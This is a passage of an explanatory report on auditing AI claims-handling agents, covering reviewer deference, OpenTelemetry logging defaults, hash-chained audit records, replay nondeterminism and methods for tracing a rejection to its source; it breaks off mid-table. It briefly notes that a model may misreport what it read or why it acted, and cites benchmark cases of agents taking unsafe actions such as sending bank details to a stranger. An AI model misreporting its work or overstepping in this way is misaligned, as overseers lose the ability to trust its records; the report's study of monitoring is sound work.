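Telling reviewers to check more carefully may not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding faults varied considerably. A claims handler could likewise check the policy wording, the dates on the form and the amount, and feel sure of the rejection without opening the plumber's report.

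None of these experiments involved insurance claims. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the evidence on human oversight comes from controlled studies with artificial tasks. Deference can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits.

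Escalation is pointless if the reviewer always follows the agent. Suppose again that the agent is right 85% of the time. If the reviewer confirms every recommendation, each escalated claim still costs an average of $90 in errors, plus $30 for the review. The total of $120 is more than the $90 it would cost to let the agent decide alone.

Handovers between AI models offer a partial parallel. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that a stronger model taking over from a weaker one completed more tasks when it did not receive the weaker model's record of its work. Telling the stronger model that the record came from a different model helped only a little. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, removing the record made the results worse. This doesn't show how people behave, but it is a reason to doubt that a fuller handover is always better.

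For the leak claim, the insurer could show the handler the claim form, the policy and the plumber's report first, and the agent's note only after she has formed a view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this as a known remedy, along with asking reviewers to document why they agree or disagree and auditing a sample of their agreements. Such reviews take longer. If the extra time raises the cost of a review from $30 to $60, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and the agent should decide more claims without a human.

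### Whether choosing cases for review is part of the decision

Health insurers often say that AI does not deny care. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements.

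Stacie Sutter, an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, told TechTarget that this is technically true but incomplete. She was speaking mainly about prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Software approves the simple requests and sends the rest to a clinician, so "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway", she said. Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, which gives it an interest in the dispute. She gave no figures on how routing affects denials.

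However, her point about selection follows from the design. Suppose an agent may pay claims but not reject them. Out of 1,000 claims, it pays 700 and sends 300 to handlers, who reject 60. Humans made all 60 rejections, but the agent chose which claims they reviewed. Only the 300 claims it passed on could be rejected, and 20% of them were.

These numbers alone would not show that the agent treated anyone unfairly, because it may have escalated the weaker claims. The insurer could check by sending handlers some claims that the agent would have paid, without marking which ones they are. If the handlers rejected some of those too, the outcome would depend partly on whether the agent escalated the claim. Sutter wants insurers to publish the factors that AI uses to evaluate cases, and the approval, denial and overturn rates for cases that go to a clinician and those that don't.

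The policyholder is unlikely to learn any of this from a rejection letter. The handler's reason for rejecting the claim may be accurate and complete, but it doesn't explain why a handler looked at this claim and not a similar one.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

An older system shows how little a human decision can add. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, which the American health insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. PxDx compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses, and flagged the claims that didn't match. Company doctors then signed the denials. PxDx was not an agent and did not use a language model.

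According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records.

Cheap review changed which claims Cigna denied. Under the usual process, a denial could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so paying a small claim was often cheaper. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. It also expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so most mistaken denials would have cost it little.

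Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a letter saying that his $350 vitamin D test was "not medically necessary". According to ProPublica, Cigna denied the claim because it didn't match the list, and the doctor who signed the letter had made no medical judgment. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

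Reviewers can also be under pressure to agree. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged that review speed affected raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, a program called nH Predict estimated how long patients would need rehabilitation. The company set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the estimates, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

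Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In its answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The case remains undecided. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Both sides proposed a schedule in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) under which written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027.

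## What the records of a run keep and lose

A policyholder may appeal a rejection months after an agent made it. The agent's context no longer exists by then, so the insurer has to rely on what it stored during the run. If it used the default settings of a common logging standard, it stored the time and type of each step but almost none of the text.

### What a standard log keeps of the leak claim

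Many monitoring tools use formats from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how programs report their activity. The basic unit is a span, which records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, with its start and end times. The spans from one run form a trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a span should contain when a program uses a language model. For a model call, this includes the model requested, the model that responded, and the number of tokens read and written. Logging software should leave out the instructions, inputs and outputs unless the customer opts in. It is also optional to record what the agent asked a tool for and what the tool returned.

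The table applies these defaults to the leak claim, assuming that the software fills in every recommended field.

| Step | What the log keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the claim form | Time, model, token counts | The claim form |
| 2. Fetches the policy | Time, name of the tool | The policy requested and the wording returned |
| 3. Summarises the plumber's report | Time, model, token counts | The report and the summary |
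| 4. Checks past claims | Time, name of the tool | The claims history as it stood that day |
| 5. Gets a fraud score | Time, name of the tool | The score and the version of the classifier |
| 6. Compacts the context | Time, model, token counts | The text before and after |
| 7. Applies the exclusion | Time, model, token counts | The context and the conclusion |
| 8. Rejects the claim | Time, name of the tool | The details sent to the claims system |
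| 9. Writes the letter | Time, model, token counts | The letter, though the insurer has a copy elsewhere |

This is better than a log of tool calls alone, which has no entries for steps 3, 6 and 7. An engineer can see that the model ran at step 7 and how much text it read. She might also guess that step 6 was a compaction, because the number of tokens read drops sharply afterwards, but the conventions on OpenTelemetry's main website had no field for marking a step as a compaction.

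The defaults are better suited to diagnosing performance problems. OpenTelemetry's introductory guide *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. Times and token counts could reveal a slow tool or repeated attempts, but they are little help to a householder who disputes how long her pipe leaked.

OpenTelemetry leaves out the text because it is often large and sensitive. For live systems where size or sensitivity is a problem, it recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span. It had not yet settled on a standard way to record these references. The conventions also allow logging software to shorten messages, so even an insurer that opts in to recording the text may keep only part of the plumber's report.

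OpenTelemetry's conventions are unfinished. *Moved*, a notice on the old site, says they now have their own repository, and the software vendor TrueFoundry reports that the repository still labels them as in development. Existing tools are supposed to keep producing the older format by default, so an insurer with two tools may get records in two formats.

### The context at step 7

If the insurer opts in, the log contains the messages the model received at each call, in order. The entry for step 7 would include the agent's instructions and the compacted summary. An engineer could see that the plumber's "may" was no longer in the messages the agent had when it applied the exclusion. To find out where the word disappeared, she would also need the entries for steps 3 and 6.

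Storing every input takes a lot of space, because each one repeats most of the one before. If every step adds *k* tokens and nothing removes any, the inputs of *n* steps add up to

k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

For a run of 100 steps, this is 5,050*k* tokens, about 50 times the 100*k* tokens of distinct text. An insurer could avoid the repetition by storing each piece of text once and listing which pieces the model received at each step. Keeping only the final context would take even less storage, but it would lose whatever compaction had removed.

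*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which compaction kept an average of only 17% of the constraints that users had set. The test covered users' instructions, so it does not show how often a summary leaves out the doubt in a plumber's report. The result is still a good reason to store the full text before each compaction.

### Documents, databases and versions that change

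Agents often search a set of documents and read the ones that seem most relevant. Suppose that at step 3 the agent also received a water bill showing normal use until five days before the claim. The bill would be evidence against a long leak, but the summary does not mention it. Without a record of the search results, the insurer cannot tell whether the agent ignored the bill or never received it. An agent that never received it needs a better search, while one that ignored it may need better instructions or a better model.

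OpenTelemetry also makes the list of retrieved documents optional. Each entry should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. That is enough only if the insurer keeps the same version of the document under that identifier.

Databases change too. Once the agent has rejected the leak claim, the rejection becomes part of the householder's claims history, so anyone who repeats the lookup from step 4 will get a longer history than the agent did. If the log stores the query without the result, no one can recover the earlier history from the log, although some databases keep dated copies of their records.

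The agent's instructions may also have changed by the time of an appeal. Suppose the insurer adds a line in June telling the agent to ask whenever a start date is uncertain. An engineer who reads the June instructions while investigating a March rejection will wonder why the agent ignored a rule that didn't exist yet. The policy database may cause similar confusion if it returns this year's wording for a claim that fell under last year's.

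OpenTelemetry's conventions have a field for the name of the model, and its list of attributes includes one for the version of the agent. The edition on the main website had no separate field for the version of the instructions. An insurer could use the agent's version number to track the instructions if it issues a new number whenever anyone edits them. The insurer would have to add its own record of which version of the policy wording was used.

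### Why an unchanged replay may end differently

If all the inputs are stored, the insurer might run the agent on the claim again with nothing changed, but the agent may still reach a different decision.

One cause is sampling, the chance involved in how a model picks its words. Suppose the agent drops the plumber's "may" in 60% of runs and then always rejects the claim, but always escalates it when it keeps the word. A single replay from the start would have a 40% chance of escalation. Twenty replays would give a rough idea of how often the agent rejects this claim. If the insurer replayed only step 7 from its stored context, the agent would reject the claim every time, because that context already presents the long leak as fact.

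Operators can often reduce randomness with a setting called temperature. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that controls the random choices. OpenTelemetry has fields for both, but describes the seed only as making the same result "more likely".

A model's outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, when it always takes the most probable next token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With rounding to three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 is rounded to 100 each time, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything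 it writes afterwards may differ.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent a Qwen3 model the same request 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, asking it to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then rewrote parts of the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, and all 1,000 answers were the same, though the software ran more slowly. An insurer that runs its own model could do this too, but one that rents a model would depend on the provider to do it.

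Data left on the server can also affect a decision. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of open-weight models in which an abandoned attempt changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though its text was no longer in the request. The server had kept intermediate calculations from that attempt. A replay on a fresh server would not have them, so its result could differ from the original.

The original model may no longer be available either. Providers retire old models, and some replace a model without changing its name, as Kapoor and colleagues found. An insurer that uses an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping a copy.

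Tool results also complicate the replay. If the agent checks the claims history again, it will find its own earlier rejection. The insurer can prevent this by supplying the stored result instead of querying the live database. But if the agent does something new, such as asking for a photograph, the insurer has no stored result to give it.

### A record each time information moves

Shah and Kathrotia propose a more detailed format in which the software around the model writes a record whenever information moves, for example when a tool result enters the context or a summary replaces older text. The model does not write these records itself, because it may misreport what it read or why it acted.

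The format relies on hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a text. Changing the text almost certainly changes its hash. Each record has six parts, shown here for the compaction in the leak case.

| Part of the record | Example at step 6 |
|---|---|
| Type of transfer, step, session, time and the hash of the previous record | Compaction, with the case number and time |
| Who or what acted, for whom and with what authority | The model, acting for the insurer |
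| Identifiers, hashes and labels for the text that went in | The plumber's report, the agent's summary of it, the policy and the rest of the context |
| The same for the text that came out, with pointers to full copies | The new summary and a pointer to the old context |
| Checks and their results | Whether the policy number and the amount are still there |
| Saved states, for actions and for undoing them | Empty, because step 6 only rewrites text |

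The labels show how far to trust a piece of text and how sensitive it is. In tests of their own software, Shah and Kathrotia found that a compaction record took a median of 81.6 microseconds to produce, and the other seven types took 12.5 to 22.1. The average record was 524 bytes. If a claim like the leak produced 20 records, they would take up about 10 kilobytes, and a million such claims would take up about 10 gigabytes.

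These figures do not include the stored documents or any check that needs a model. A simple program can check whether a policy number is still present after compaction, but detecting that "may have begun" had become "began" would probably take another model call, which is much slower and could itself go wrong.

### What an auditor needs from the records

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability means that someone can determine whether a system followed its rules and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability means that the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means reconstructing what happened from that evidence. An insurer could therefore pay for a thorough audit of the leak claim and learn little, because its agent never stored the evidence the auditor needed.

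They argue that an audit has to establish what the system did, in what context, whether it followed its rules, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is reliable. The context includes failed attempts. Suppose the agent tried to escalate the leak claim, got an error from the handlers' queue, and then rejected the claim. A log of only successful steps would omit the attempt to escalate.

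A program that checks a rule against the log can find that the agent followed the rule, that it broke the rule, or that the log does not contain enough to decide. Suppose the insurer forbids its agent to apply the 14-day exclusion unless a document in the file gives the start date. If the log has no field for the source of the date, nobody can use it to check this rule for any claim, however many other events it contains. The framework covers only rules that a program can check, so it leaves out questions such as whether the agent read the plumber's report fairly.

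Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools they helped develop. They scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

The scan did not examine logs. The researchers treat poor security as a sign that the harder requirements of auditing are also unmet. That is plausible, but a system with a security flaw may still keep complete records. None of the six projects is a claims system, and only 134 of the 617 findings fell into the scanner's highest confidence category. The scan therefore provides little evidence of whether an insurer could reconstruct a decision to reject a claim.

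The result on delay is more directly useful. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a protected record. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the researchers' figure of 1 to 30 seconds for a typical model call. The leak claim has four tool calls, so the total delay would be around 33 milliseconds.

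Aegis also raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If these errors were independent, a claim with four calls would have nearly a 5% chance of an unnecessary interruption. Because Aegis works on tool calls, it would also miss steps in which the agent only writes text.

### Recovering authorship without a log

The third set of results concerns missing logs. The researchers slightly altered how each agent picks its words, which leaves a statistical signal in the text. Someone with the right key can later use the signal to work out which agent wrote which passage.

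In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens correctly. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was only 21.51% to 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for other methods. The method's reliability therefore depends heavily on the conditions.

An operator has to add the signal while the agents are writing, so the method cannot help with old cases. Insurers that rent a model usually cannot add the signal because they cannot change how the model picks words. If several agents had handled the leak case, the method might show which one wrote that the leak "began" weeks ago, but it could not recover the plumber's original wording or show whether the rejection followed the policy.

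### Showing that nobody has changed the records

Nian and colleagues describe four levels of protection for records. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. A hash-chained log links each entry to the one before it, and a signed log adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Aegis reaches the highest level.

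In a hash chain, the program calculates the hash of each record from its contents and the previous hash:

hₜ = H(recordₜ, hₜ₋₁)

If someone later changes the record of step 3 so that the summary reads "may have begun", h₃ changes too and no longer matches the value stored with step 4, so an auditor can detect the edit.

In a dispute, however, the insurer is both a party to the case and the keeper of the log. If it controls all the records and the signing key, it could in principle change a record, rebuild the whole chain and sign it again. Regularly giving the latest hash to an outside organization would expose the change, because the rebuilt chain would end in a different hash.

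A tamper-protected record can still be false. If the agent wrote that the leak "began" weeks ago, a signed log proves that the agent wrote this, but not that it is true.

### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give guidance on logging in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement on AI safety research priorities. The Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The guidance does not itself create a legal duty to keep logs.

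It recommends that agent developers log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log the agent's reasoning, including how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Deployers, such as insurers, should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent.

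In the leak case, a log like this would contain nearly everything that the default settings leave out. But the influence of retrieved information is harder to log than the other requested items. Software can record that the plumber's report entered the context, but it cannot directly observe how much the report affected the decision. The agent could write its own entry on influence, but that would be only a stated reason, and many providers withhold the full reasoning.

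A log meant to explain an agent's decisions can end up recording only its actions. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit trail that should show why an agent decided to act. The sample entry written before each action has fields for the time, the session, the action's name and its phase, but none for a reason, though it is only a short code example.

Under the guidance from Singapore, developers should also let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. In a claims department, the user is probably the handler. The agent was not working for the householder, although she has the most interest in the record.

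### Privacy and retention

The fullest log is also the riskiest to keep. A health claim may contain diagnoses and test results, and a property claim may contain bank details and photographs of someone's home. Bengio and colleagues cite guidance from Google that logs are a target for attackers and should be protected separately. Al Wathba's system stores no prompts or outputs, which limits what a thief could steal but also leaves an auditor with less to review.

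Under European privacy law, organizations must limit personal data to what they need. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, blacking out sensitive details and encrypting the rest, but acknowledge they have not shown which of these methods would leave enough evidence for an audit. Removing names should do little harm in the leak case, but shortening the plumber's report could remove the one word that matters.

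If the insurer deletes the report after two years but keeps its hash, it can confirm that a copy kept by the householder is the same document, but it cannot recover the wording if no copy survives. A hash can also leak information, because an outsider can guess a short text such as "diabetes", calculate its hash and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest hashes that require a secret key.

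### Records split between companies

The model, the fraud classifier, the claims system and the software that runs the agent's loop may come from four companies. Each may keep its own log, with its own case numbers and retention period. The insurer might see a high fraud score but not the classifier's inputs, and the classifier's vendor might not know what the agent did with the score.

Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping such records consistent. If a vendor runs it, the insurer needs a contract that gives it access to the logs for as long as policyholders can appeal. Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the underlying technical question of how several companies could reach a joint finding when none of them holds the complete record.

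### Why a complete log does not identify the cause

Suppose the insurer solves these problems and has a complete log of the leak claim. The context at step 7 contains the exclusion, the statement that the leak began weeks ago, the claims history and a high fraud score. The agent had all of this before it rejected the claim, and any of it could have contributed.

A reader can use the log to rule out anything that never entered the context as a reason for the decision. But the log cannot show whether the agent relied on the exclusion or would have rejected the claim for its fraud score anyway. To find out, someone would have to rerun step 7 several times with a different fraud score and everything else unchanged.

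## Methods for tracing a decision to its source

An engineer with a complete log of the leak claim can look for the cause of the rejection by deleting parts of the record, having another model search it, or changing a fact and running the agent again. These methods vary widely in the resources they require, and with some of them she ends up answering a different question from the one she had in mind.

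### Deleting a step and measuring the effect

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. An engineer who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to produce a particular action, such as the tool call that rejects a claim. She can then delete something from the context and recalculate the likelihood. The agent doesn't have to act again, because the model only scores the action already in the log.

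Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score each sentence partly by how far the log-probability of the action falls without it:

drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

Here a is the action, C is the context and s is the sentence. A drop of 0.69 means that deleting the sentence halves the probability of the action.

To avoid testing every sentence in a long run, they first look for the important steps. They show the model the history one piece at a time and record how much each piece raises the log-probability:

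gain(i) = log p(a | first i pieces) − log p(a | first i − 1 pieces)

They then score the sentences in the pieces with the highest gain. Each sentence's final score also includes a "hold" term, log p(a | s) − log p(a | C), which compares the sentence on its own with the full context.

In one case, a family finance assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 ergonomic chair. The earlier message with the highest gain was one in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the top-ranked sentence in that message was about earning $800 with it. The agent had apparently generalized from one success. Nothing in the run counted as an error, so a search for errors would have missed this.

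The evidence for the method is thin. Qian and colleagues tested it on eight runs they had constructed, with Llama 3.1 70B as both the agent and the scorer. Five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely led to the action, and only sentences marked by all five counted as correct. The top-scoring sentence was correct 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for a version that used only deletion. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, a difference of two cases. The test also measures agreement with human readers, who were guessing at the cause.

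### When the same fact appears twice

Suppose the agent in the leak case never compacted its context and wrote in its notes at both step 3 and step 5 that the leak began weeks ago. The engineer deletes these statements and gets the following results, which are invented for this example.

| What she deletes | Probability of rejection | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | |
| The statement at step 3 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
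| The repeat at step 5 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.20 | 1.50 |

The agent would rarely have rejected the claim without the length of the leak, but deleting either statement of that length hardly changes the decision because the other remains. This problem is common because agents constantly restate information in summaries, plans and forms. The engineer could delete steps in pairs, but a run of 40 steps has 780 pairs. Shapley values, which average each step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added, would divide the credit between the two statements but take even more calculations.

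The gain score gives most of the credit to the first statement, which is what the engineer wants here, but the score depends on the order of events. The exclusion entered the context at step 2, before anything in the file pointed to a long leak, so its gain would be small. The statement at step 3 would get nearly all the credit for a rejection that needed both. If the agent had fetched the policy later, the exclusion would have got the credit instead. The hold term doesn't solve this, because a sentence about a leak, without the policy or the claim, is unlikely to make the model reject anything.

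In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used deletion and step-by-step gain as baselines on a benchmark of long agent runs. Performance depended substantially on whether the source was close to the action, far from it or part of a chain.

The householder also complains that the agent turned "may have begun" into "began", and deletion tests something slightly different. Deleting the summary at step 3 leaves the agent with no information about when the leak began. To test the effect of the changed wording, the engineer has to replace "began" with "may have begun" in the summary.

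An insurer whose model service doesn't provide token probabilities could run the calculations on a different model it controls, which raises the question of whether one model can explain another's decision.

### Searching the record with a smaller model

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, use small models to search the records of larger ones. They note that one action can have several sources. For example, an agent might cancel a flight reservation because of the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, using a reservation number from an earlier message. An auditor therefore has to state whether she wants to trace the reasons for the cancellation or the source of the reservation number.

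The A3Bench benchmark contains 1,396 audit questions about simulated agent runs. Each question has one correct source, which is the step or policy clause where the relevant information first took effect. Usually, several later steps carried that information forward. The questions fall into four kinds, shown here with equivalents for a claims agent.

| Kind of question | Example for a claims agent | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
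|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which rule governs this rejection? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | Where did "14 days or more" come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Effect of an earlier failure | Why did the agent look up the policy twice? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behavior | What led the agent to send bank details to a stranger? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The last two columns show how often each system found the correct source.

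The method gives a small model (2 to 3 billion parameters) the record up to the action, then has it choose between the action the agent took and an alternative. If the question is about a policy, the alternative is to delay the action until the policy's conditions are met. If the question is about a value, the alternative is to act without committing to that value. The program measures how strongly the small model prefers the actual action. It runs the comparison twice, with the options in a different order, and averages the results.

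Next, the program calculates a gradient for every token in the record. The gradient measures how much the preference would change if the numbers representing that token changed slightly. One backward pass through the model produces all the gradients, whereas deletion needs a separate calculation for each step. On these runs, the procedure took two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with an average of 41 forward passes for deletion.

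Gradients can be large for tokens that have nothing to do with the question, such as formatting. The program therefore gives more weight to tokens that resemble the words in the question:

w = g × exp(r / c)

Here g is the size of the token's gradient, r is the token's similarity to the question on a scale from −1 to 1, and c controls how much similarity affects the weight. With c = 0.1, which the researchers used for two of their three small models, a token with a similarity of 0.3 gets about 20 times the weight of a token with the same gradient size and a similarity of zero. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of the number of tokens, so that a long document doesn't score highest just because it is long.

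Three small models each rank the steps. If all three put the same step first, the system returns that step. Otherwise, a fourth model with 4 billion parameters chooses from their top candidates. The three models agreed on about 38% of the questions, and in those cases their shared answer was right 77% of the time, so agreement is a rough sign of reliability.

### How good the results are

On 1,041 questions that the researchers had not used for tuning, the system found 64.5% of the sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best frontier model they tried, found 60.4% when given the record and the question, though stronger frontier models have come out since. The system took 7.4 seconds per question and Claude took 14.1, but they ran on different hardware.

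The system's overall lead over Claude is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap (61% to 68% for the system and 57% to 64% for Claude). Reviewers also flagged 246 of the 1,396 questions because another source was plausible. Without those questions, the system's lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.5. If the four kinds of question are also weighted equally, Claude leads by 66.4% to 65.0%.

The differences between kinds of question matter more to an insurer. On policy questions, Claude often chose a general statement of what the agent could do instead of the clause that applied. In one retail case, an agent asked a customer to confirm a new address before saving it. The system found the clause that required confirmation, while Claude pointed to a line that began with a statement that the agent could help users.

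The system did badly at finding where values came from, and in 73.3% of its mistakes on these questions, it named a step that only repeated the information. In one run, a ZIP code first appeared in an old order at step 12, but the system named step 17, where the agent used it. If asked where the long leak came from, it could similarly name the compaction at step 6 and miss the summary at step 3.

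A trace must also identify the intermediate steps, and both the system and Claude recovered exactly the right set for only about 30% of the questions.

The more basic limitation is that the small models never examine the agent that made the decision. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method traces the visible history, not the agent's internal computation. On runs by Qwen3.5-9B, some other models found sources better than Qwen3.5-9B did, even though they were worse at reproducing its actions. That makes more sense if the task is to find where information entered a text than if it is to find what caused this particular agent to act.

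In the earlier variant, the agent would have rejected the leak claim under any policy because of its high fraud score. If an auditor asks which rule governs the rejection, a good system will return the 14-day exclusion, because that is the rule in the file that fits. This answer gives the ground for the decision, and the auditor's question already assumes that a rule was behind it.

### Finding the faulty step in a failed run

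Another line of research looks for the step where a run known to have failed went wrong. The Who&When benchmark set this task in 2025 for groups of agents working together. GPT-4o read the failed runs in three ways: all at once, step by step, and by repeatedly halving the run. According to the scores that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the best of these methods found the exact step in 16.6% of the automatically generated runs, compared with 19.1% for random guessing. On hand-built systems, the best result was 8.8%, compared with 4.2% for guessing. Liu and colleagues' own system reached 23.8% on the automatically generated runs and 15.5% on the hand-built systems.

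In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed runs and marked the first failure in each run from which the agent never recovered. The marking took people 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours in total.

The AgentRx program turns the operator's policy, the tool descriptions and the run into a list of checks. It applies the checks at each step and records every violation with the evidence. In one example, an agent said that a shop had 11 T-shirt options, and a check recounted them from the tool's output. A language model then reads the run and the violations and names the step where the run failed. For the leak claim, a useful check would be whether the summary of the plumber's report expresses the same certainty as the report.

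| Failed runs | Typical length | GPT-5 without AgentRx | GPT-5 with AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 in retail customer service | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| 42 in cloud incident response | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 44 on web and file tasks | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| 45 from two earlier benchmarks | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The percentages measure how often GPT-5 named the exact step. The abstract reports an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, which is a relative figure measured against an adapted version of the Who&When method. The gain over GPT-5 reading the same runs without help is between 2 and 13 percentage points. Each AgentRx figure comes from whichever version of the program did best on those runs. On the cloud incidents, that version used only a checklist of failure types and no record of violations. An insurer would have to choose a version before knowing which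 was best.

Automated diagnosis costs little compared with human labor. GPT-5 alone cost about 5 cents per run, and the less expensive version of AgentRx cost 18 cents. But AgentRx can mistake a symptom for the cause. In one run, an agent planned its work around a PDF that it had not actually downloaded. AgentRx instead identified the cause as a safety filter that stopped the agent much later, because that violation was easier to detect. A similar mistake in the leak case would be to identify the cause as step 7, where the agent applied the exclusion.

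Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, try to catch the error during the run. After each step, a model with 7 billion parameters receives only the steps so far and either lets the agent continue or raises an alarm. They trained it on about 2,300 successful and failed runs and report that it beat GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By their measurements, its score for locating the error exactly was up to 19.9% higher than the strongest commercial model's, and its error in placing the faulty step was about a third as large. In the leak claim, an alarm at step 3 would leave time to phone the plumber.

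Both studies depended on knowing which runs had failed. The test tasks had known correct answers, but a wrongly rejected claim looks like any other rejection until someone disputes it. Overturned appeals would give an insurer some failed runs to study, but would miss wrong rejections that policyholders didn't appeal.

A decisive step is also hard to define. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step where a correction could have turned failure into success. Their formula requires only that at least one continuation after the correction succeeds. The agent in the earlier example drops the plumber's "may" in 60% of its runs, so restarting it from step 1 would lead to an escalation 40% of the time with nothing corrected. Read literally, the formula could therefore select step 1, where the agent only read the claim form. The researchers avoid this in their labeling by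 also requiring a substantive error at the step. For runs that failed naturally, however, several language models judged whether the error was decisive, and nobody checked by correcting the step and running the agent again.

### Changing one fact and running the agent again

Replaying a claim with identical inputs can produce a different decision, so the engineer needs to compare rejection rates rather than single runs. If the agent rejects a claim 90% of the time, the decisions from two identical runs will differ 18% of the time.

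Suppose she restarts the leak claim from step 4, using the stored results of the tool calls. She does this 30 times with the summary as the agent wrote it and 30 times with "may have begun" restored. The agent rejects the claim in 27 of the first 30 runs and six of the second 30. Writing r₀ and r₁ for the two rejection rates and n for the number of runs in each group, the effect and its approximate 95% margin of error are

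effect = r₀ − r₁ = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

margin ≈ 1.96 × √[ r₀(1 − r₀)/n + r₁(1 − r₁)/n ] ≈ 0.18

Restoring the word lowers the rejection rate by somewhere between 52 and 88 percentage points, so the wording of the summary was clearly a cause. In the six remaining rejections, the compaction at step 6 may have dropped the word again.

She then restores the original summary and replaces the high fraud score with a low one. The agent now rejects the claim in 25 of 30 runs. The effect is 7 percentage points with a margin of error of 17, so the score may have had no influence or a fairly large one. With 300 runs in each group and the same rates, the margin would be about 5 points, enough to detect a small effect. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of a little under $2 per run in their tests. At that price, the 600 runs could cost more than $1,000, while a comparison with 30 runs in each group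 would cost at most about $120.

Two causes can also hide each other here, as two copies of a fact did under deletion. Suppose either the long leak or the high fraud score is enough for the agent to reject the claim. The engineer might then see these results.

| Wording of the summary | High fraud score | Low fraud score |
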